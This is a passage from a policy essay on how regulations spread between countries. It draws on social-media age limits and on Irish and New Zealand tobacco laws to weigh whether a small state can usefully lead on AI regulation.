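Some of this, however, is governments responding to the same concerns rather than copying Australia. France passed a law in 2023 requiring parental consent for under-15s to use social media, and Florida banned accounts for under-14s in early 2024, both before Australia acted. Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation*, a 2024 bestseller that blames smartphones and social media for teenagers' mental illness, influenced politicians in several countries, including the state premier who started the Australian campaign. Australia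 probably sped up a change that was already under way.

National attitudes to the state did little to predict which countries joined in. On Gelfand's scale of cultural tightness, Australia scores 4.4, Spain 5.4 and Malaysia 11.8, among the highest, yet all three settled on a minimum age of 16 for social media. In a 2025 Ipsos survey of 30 countries, an average of 71% of people thought that children under 14 should not be allowed on social media. Attitudes can hardly block a rule that most people want almost everywhere. The rule is also easier to accept because it binds companies and protects children, the two conditions under which people in the health studies accepted intrusive measures. A limit on what adults may do online would be a much harder test of whether rules can spread despite differences in national attitudes.

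### Do local attitudes filter what governments copy?

If public tolerance for compulsion affected how rules spread, a strict rule would be weaker when it reached countries where people dislike orders from the state. The best numbers on this come from American cities. In Shipan and Volden's learning model, each extra percentage point of smokers in a state's population lowered a city's odds of adopting an antismoking rule by about 4%. A city in a state with 30% smokers had odds a third lower than a similar city in a state with 20%, so the people a rule would affect can slow its spread.

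General attitudes to government mattered less than people's stake in the particular rule. Cities in states with more liberal governments were, if anything, slightly less likely to adopt the rules, perhaps because campaigners there could go to the state instead. Higher city spending per resident, which the researchers take as a sign of an activist local government, was clearly associated with adoption in only one of the four models that tested the mechanisms separately.

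The changes Vietnam and Kazakhstan made also fit poorly with the idea that public tolerance filters which foreign rules a country adopts. Vietnamese legislators removed a restriction on surveillance in public places, duties on developers of general-purpose models, and heavy fines on large companies. Few ordinary people would have resented these rules. Vietnam is a one-party state that says it wants to become a technology power, and the changes suited its police and foreign investors. Siegmann and Anderljung had similarly thought China unlikely to copy protections against the state's own use of AI.

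Cost may also affect which rules spread. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that developing countries will choose between the European, Chinese and Indian models based more on the cost of adopting them than on the quality of the rights they offer. India's data protection law borrowed much of the EU's vocabulary but not its structure. Cost would also explain why labelling rules, which are cheap, reached Vietnam and Kazakhstan almost unchanged, and why Vietnam dropped the testing of powerful models, which needs expert staff.

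Some evidence suggests that national attitudes do matter. Denmark's exception for parents may reflect a view that families should decide such things. Attitudes could also weaken a copied rule later, when officials enforce it. It is hard to tell whether the public in Vietnam or Kazakhstan resists compulsion, because people there have few ways to show it. A better test would be whether a country with free elections and a public hostile to state control copies the AI Act's duties in full or cuts them back.

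Colorado comes closest to what the filter theory predicts, because it is an American state that cut back EU-style duties. But companies and the federal government pushed for the cuts, not voters. Employers and developers seem to play the part in AI rules that smokers played in the American cities.

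## Can a small state usefully go first?

AI rules have so far spread mostly from large markets, and a small state (one with roughly ten million people or fewer) has far less power over foreign companies than the EU. If it influences others, it will do so mostly by example. Two tobacco laws, from countries of about four and five million people, show how much the effect of an example can vary.

### Ireland's smoking ban

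On 29 March 2004 Ireland became the first country to ban smoking in nearly all enclosed workplaces, including pubs. Publicans had called the ban unworkable and refused to police it. Howell's *Smoke-free bars in Ireland* collects the early results. Inspectors made 26,627 visits in the first six months and found 94% compliance. Complaints to a telephone line fell from 1,524 in the first month to 145 in September, and only 11 of some 7,000 bars had needed prosecuting. Official figures for the first nine months showed bar sales down 3.8% in value and 5.8% in volume, while publicans claimed a fall of 15% to 25%. The trade had been shrinking since 2001.

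Before the ban, 67% of the public and nearly 40% of smokers supported it. A few months afterwards, 82% of the public did, although the first survey covered only bars and restaurants and the second covered the whole workplace rule. Howell's account is enthusiastic, but its inspection and sales figures come from public bodies.

Inspectors were still enforcing Ireland's smoking ban after twenty years, with fines of €3,000, and 74 countries had complete indoor bans, according to *20 years since Ireland banned smoking indoors with 800,000 fewer smokers today* (2024) by the HSE, Ireland's health service. The HSE treats all 74 as followers of Ireland, which gives Ireland too much credit. Norway and New Zealand had passed their own laws before the Irish one took effect, and several American states already had smoke-free bars. Scotland is a clearer case of learning from Ireland. Its first minister,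 Jack McConnell, had been sceptical of a ban, but he went to Dublin in August 2004 to see how it was working and announced a Scottish one that November.

### New Zealand's generation ban

New Zealand passed a much more radical law in December 2022. It would have cut the number of shops selling tobacco from July 2024, removed most of the nicotine from cigarettes from April 2025 and, from January 2027, permanently banned sales to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009. *Support for and likely impacts of endgame measures*, a survey study of smokers and recent quitters, gives these dates. None of the three measures took effect. After the 2023 election, the National Party promised its two smaller coalition partners that it would repeal them, and Parliament did so in February 2024 under an urgent procedure with no public hearings.

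In a 1News poll of 1,002 eligible voters that month, 60% opposed removing the measures and 30% were in favour. Health Coalition Aotearoa's *Survey shows public back Smokefree law* reports that 67% of respondents to a poll commissioned by campaigners wanted to keep them.

*Looking back and planning ahead* (Hoek, Waa and colleagues, 2025) compares ministers' speeches with tobacco companies' submissions. Both called the law prohibition and warned that it would hand the market to criminals. These shared arguments may reflect lobbying, but the researchers concede that it is hard to document how companies lobby politicians. Another possible explanation for the repeal is revenue, since the incoming finance minister had said that the extra tobacco tax would help pay for tax cuts. The law was also easy to repeal because, like Colorado's AI Act, it had not yet taken effect.

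But other countries adopted the idea. On 1 November 2025 the Maldives, with a little over half a million people, barred anyone born on or after 1 January 2007 from buying, selling or using tobacco. The ban also covers tourists (WHO, *Passing the Torch to a Tobacco-Free Generation*, 2025). Britain's version became law in April 2026 (Partridge, *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent*, 2026). From 1 January 2027 it will be an offence to sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, or for an adult to buy it for them (Department of Health and Social Care, *Selling tobacco, herbal smoking products and cigarette papers*, 2026).

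The shared birth date and starting month in New Zealand's and Britain's laws are weaker evidence of copying than they seem. People born on 1 January 2009 turn 18 on 1 January 2027, so any government that kept 18 as the starting age and began that month would have chosen the same birth date. The idea is also older than New Zealand's law. Researchers in Singapore proposed it in 2010, and the town of Brookline, Massachusetts, adopted a version in 2020. New Zealand showed that a national parliament would vote for it. The British government announced its plan in October 2023, weeks before New Zealand's reversal, and a new government of the other main party kept the plan after the reversal.

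New Zealand may still bring back its ban. Labour promised in August 2026 to restore it, according to Health Coalition Aotearoa's *Election 2026* (2026). The governing coalition fell short of a majority in November's final count, and the prime minister, Christopher Luxon, needs the support of the centrist Opportunity Party to stay in office (Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026)).

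Survival at home and influence abroad are therefore separate outcomes, and small first movers have produced every combination of the two.

| Law | At home | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, smoke-free workplaces, 2004 | kept | many countries followed |
| New Zealand, generation ban on tobacco, 2022 | repealed before it began | the Maldives and the UK passed versions |
| Singapore, ban on selling chewing gum, 1992 | kept, with an exception for medical gum | no followers |
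| Denmark, tax on saturated fat, 2011 | repealed after 15 months | no followers |

Foreign officials can borrow a law's text, and the idea that such a law is possible, whatever happens to the original. Whether the original survives depends on domestic matters such as coalition deals and who has adapted to it.

### Singapore

Singapore has mostly declined to pass strict AI laws, though it looks well placed to be the first small state to do so. In the Ipsos survey, 81% of its people trusted the government to regulate AI, the highest share recorded. The agency in charge, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), both promotes and regulates the digital economy. Its 2024 framework for generative AI gives companies voluntary guidance in nine areas, from training data to incident reporting. IMDA also offers two free toolkits, AI Verify and Project Moonshot, which companies can use voluntarily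 to test their own systems. It added a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026.

Singapore is willing to impose penalties when it sees a specific harm. A law passed in October 2024 bans realistic deepfakes of candidates during election campaigns. Individuals face up to a year in prison, and platforms that ignore an order to remove the deepfakes face fines of up to S$1 million. But Singapore has no law that binds the companies that build general-purpose AI models.

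Industrial policy probably explains this better than public attitudes do. *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, mentions investment commitments of more than $850 million from Google and about $9.4 billion from Amazon. Singapore also hosts Huawei and Alibaba and tries to stay on good terms with both Washington and Beijing. A strict law on developers would endanger that position no matter how much Singaporeans trusted the people enforcing it.

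Singapore promotes the voluntary approach abroad. In 1992 it helped found the Forum of Small States, an informal group at the United Nations that has 108 members. In September 2024 Singapore and Rwanda compiled IMDA's *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024) from members' experience. Members had reported being short of money, data and skilled people, and lacking a home market big enough to give them a say in how companies develop AI. On regulation, one approach the playbook recommends is to start with existing laws, such as those on privacy or misinformation, check whether they cover the new risks, and add guidelines. Its examples include New Zealand's advice to civil servants on using generative AI and Malta's teaching of AI ethics in schools.

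The playbook's effect is hard to measure, because a government that issues a guideline after reading it might have done so anyway. Most of the advice costs little and is uncontroversial, and a member short of regulators could follow it now, so it should spread more easily than the AI Act. But a country that adopted all of it would still have no measures near the top of the ladder of stringency.

### Denmark and El Salvador

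Denmark's best-known move is its government's June 2025 proposal to use copyright law against deepfakes by giving everyone a right over their own face, body and voice. Parties holding about nine in ten seats in parliament backed it. Anyone depicted in a realistic imitation could demand that a platform take it down and could claim compensation, with an exception for parody and satire. The culture minister spoke of severe fines for platforms that didn't comply, and planned to promote the idea to other governments while Denmark held the EU's rotating presidency. The proposal would bind platforms and people who share imitations, but not companies that train models.

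Denmark couldn't easily have gone further on its own, because the AI Act largely prevents member states from adding stricter national duties in the areas it covers. Member states can still go first on enforcement. In May 2025 Denmark became the first to pass a national law naming the authorities that would enforce the Act's bans. Many others missed the deadline, and only eight of the 27 had named a single point of contact, as Deasey-Weinstein notes in *When the framework doesn't fit*, written after the May 2026 deal on the Act's delay.

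El Salvador passed an AI law in February 2025 that set up a national AI agency and aims to attract developers, partly by shielding them from liability when other people misuse their systems. Passing an AI law early is therefore no sign of being strict. President Nayib Bukele's party controls nearly the whole legislature and could have passed almost any law.

### The case for going first

The simplest argument for a small state going first is that it can move quickly. Deasey-Weinstein leads AI work for the Cayman Islands, a British territory of 89,000 people with no AI regulator. Deasey-Weinstein describes getting every relevant decision-maker into one room, then piloting, testing and revising an approach within months. The Caymans plan to give AI duties to the existing financial regulator and the ombudsman instead of creating a new body. Deasey-Weinstein wants larger countries to treat such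 places as testing grounds.

A short chain of decisions also makes a law easier to undo. New Zealand's parliament has one chamber, which is part of why it could repeal the generation ban within months of an election. Suppose that changing the law requires the consent of two actors in a small state and five in a large one, and that each has a 70% chance of agreeing, whether a government wants to pass a rule or a later government wants to repeal it. The small state has a 49% chance (0.7²) of passing the rule and a 51% chance of then keeping it, so the chance of a lasting rule is about 25%. For the large state, the chances are 17% and 83%, which gives 14%. If each actor instead has a 90% chance of agreeing, the large state is more likely to end up with a lasting rule, at 24% against 15%. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that short chains help most when a rule is hard to pass anywhere.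 When a rule is popular but has determined opponents, a small state may pass it quickly and repeal it soon after.

The second argument is that a small state has power over AI used within its borders. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, distinguish developer states, mainly the United States and China, from deployer states, where businesses adapt models that others have built. A bank or clinic that deploys a model has an address in the country, so the regulator can fine it without help from abroad. There are many deployers, so a few large companies cannot band together to resist the rules, and companies that comply will want the rules enforced against their competitors. Deployers also have reasons to support duties on developers, since they want safer products and shared liability.

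The argument depends on a competitive market, as Hacker and colleagues acknowledge, but a very small country may have only three banks and one hospital group. Many people also use a chatbot directly from an American company, with no local deployer in between. Hacker and colleagues concede that some risks can't be handled at the point of use. For those they propose working together on international technical standards, where national standards bodies usually have one vote each, so Estonia's counts for as much as Germany's. But somebody has to write the drafts and attend the meetings, and skilled people are one of the four things that small states told Singapore they lack.

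A third suggestion, from some AI safety advocates, is that a country with no frontier developer could allow ordinary uses of AI and ban frontier development. It would lose no jobs or tax revenue, and no domestic company would lobby against the ban. Some small states do have hardware they would be giving up the option to use for frontier development. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer has about 10,000 advanced chips, each capable of roughly 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of peak speed, or about 4 × 10^18 operations per second, the machine would take nine to ten months to reach the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model in California. Nobody is likely to give a shared research computer to a single project for that long, so Switzerland would be giving up very little.

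### Leicht's case against

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues against the idea that countries outside the United States and China can steer how frontier models are built. The essay is mostly about larger powers, such as the EU and Britain, but its four main objections should apply more strongly to a country of five million.

Leicht's first objection is that such countries have little leverage. If a European rule became very burdensome, a developer could use its own economic weight and enlist the US government to get around it. Small states have even less leverage because their markets are worth less. A developer that made a profit of $7 a year per resident in every market would earn about $3.2 billion in the EU, $37 million in New Zealand and perhaps $3.5 million in the Maldives. If each government demanded a special test costing $50 million a year, the developer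 would pay for it in the EU and leave the other two markets.

The best reply is to ask for something that takes the company almost no extra work. New Zealand could require the same safety documents that the company already prepares for the EU or California. That would give New Zealand's officials information and a legal basis for acting on it, though it would not change how anyone trains a model. Leicht doubts that even the EU's transparency duties add enough to California's SB 53 to justify the effort.

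Retaliation is the second worry. Leicht argues that Washington now watches which governments impose rules on US technology companies, and doubts that a Democratic administration would welcome foreign rules either. Small states are easy to punish. The RSIS commentary mentions China's dispute with Lithuania in 2022 and the blockade of Qatar in 2017. El Salvador also dropped a rule under outside pressure. In 2021 it became the first country to make bitcoin legal tender and required businesses to accept it, though polls showed that most Salvadorans were opposed. Public opposition did not change the law, but in December 2024 the International Monetary Fund agreed to a $1.4 billion loan on condition that acceptance became voluntary, and the legislature amended the law within weeks.

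Advocates can correctly reply that a ban on frontier development at home affects no American company, so there is nothing to retaliate against. But this weakens their answer to the first objection, because a law that costs foreign developers nothing gives them no reason to change. A law that costs them a lot invites pressure from their government. A small state acting alone therefore has little room to influence foreign developers without inviting such pressure. Belonging to a larger group gives it more room, as when the EU took Lithuania's dispute with China to the World Trade Organization.

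Leicht's third point is that AI is now too prominent for rules that bind foreign technology companies to take hold the way the GDPR did. Mid-level officials could negotiate rules like the GDPR out of public view, and companies had adapted to them before anyone powerful objected.

The Irish smoking ban is a partial counterexample. The government announced it more than a year ahead, the press argued about it constantly, and a survey for a television programme found that Irish people ranked it the best thing to happen in 2004, 15 points ahead of the country's only Olympic gold medal. High salience helped the ban become established because the public supported it and could see the results. Leicht could fairly answer that Irish pubs had no foreign government behind them. Australia's age limit for social media is a closer comparison, since it binds mostly American companies, passed amid enormous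 publicity and still applies. But Australia has more than 27 million people, and the issue was children. On this evidence, I expect salience to hurt rules about technical paperwork more than rules about a harm that parents can picture, which favours Denmark's deepfake proposal over a small state's testing regime.

The last objection is that foreign campaigns damage the cause of AI safety. American advocates have to defend themselves against accusations of importing European ideas, and safety groups elsewhere seem to be using their own country's influence for a global mission. Leicht points to a paper by the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI on what it would take for middle powers to stop superintelligence. By Leicht's summary, these countries would have to threaten critical digital infrastructure in an allied country. Leicht calls the paper honest about the scale of what is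 needed, but thinks no government would agree to take such a step.

Later events have supported both sides. In a speech to the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump attacked control of AI as globalist, the association Leicht warned of. But leading American developers were calling for more oversight that same month, so American politicians can no longer dismiss the demand as purely foreign. Washington would also probably not notice a statute in a country of five million, even if it might notice a well-advertised international campaign.

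Leicht and the advocates disagree less about deployment than about laws aimed at developers. Leicht wants safety experts in these countries to work on resistance to AI-assisted crime and terrorism, on defensive technology and on the economic damage if revenue moves from local workers to American companies. Denmark's deepfake proposal and the Caymans' plans fit that programme well enough. For laws aimed at developers, staff time may be the strongest consideration for a small state. A ministry with six people who understand AI can't write a frontier-development ban, defend it abroad and prepare hospitals for cyberattacks in the same year. Advocates would say that a short ban takes little staff time, which is probably true if the ban needs no enforcement.

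### What a small state's law can change

A small state can give other countries a legal text that its own parliament has already debated and passed. New Zealand's tobacco law suggests that this works even if the law never takes effect. An AI text will lose its value faster than a tobacco text, because cigarettes changed little between 2022 and 2026, whereas any definition based on computing power needs regular revision.

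Showing that a rule works is harder, because the rule has to bind somebody. Ireland's smoking ban was persuasive because 7,000 bars had to obey it and inspectors counted how many did. A country without frontier AI developers could ban frontier development at little economic cost, but the ban would produce no inspections, complaints or sales figures, so even ten years of perfect compliance would not show that it worked.

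Other governments would learn more from rules on deployment. A small state could require hospitals and banks to report AI incidents, or platforms to remove deepfakes within a day, and then publish how many complied, what it cost them and how often the authorities had to step in. Researchers gathered useful evidence of this kind when they checked how many employers had published audits under New York City's law on auditing hiring tools. Failures are worth publishing too, a point Deasey-Weinstein also makes about small jurisdictions' experience. Such results would still leave some doubt about how the rules would work in larger countries, where the regulated companies have more money and more influence in parliament.

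Each small state also has a vote at the UN. The forum's 108 members are more than half of the UN's 193, though they fall short of the 129 needed for a two-thirds majority and don't vote as a bloc. Two nuclear treaties show the influence and limits of such votes. Ireland proposed a UN resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, won unanimous support for one in 1961, and was the first country to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. The proposal suited the United States and the Soviet Union, which both wanted fewer nuclear powers. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons came into force in 2021 after 50 ratifications, mostly from small and middle-sized countries. No country with nuclear weapons has joined it, so it binds none of them.

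A treaty on frontier AI could follow either path. Small states could draft it, sign it first and bring it into force, and a ban already in their own law would make their signature more credible. Whether the treaty restrained developers would depend on the United States and China, where nearly all of them are.
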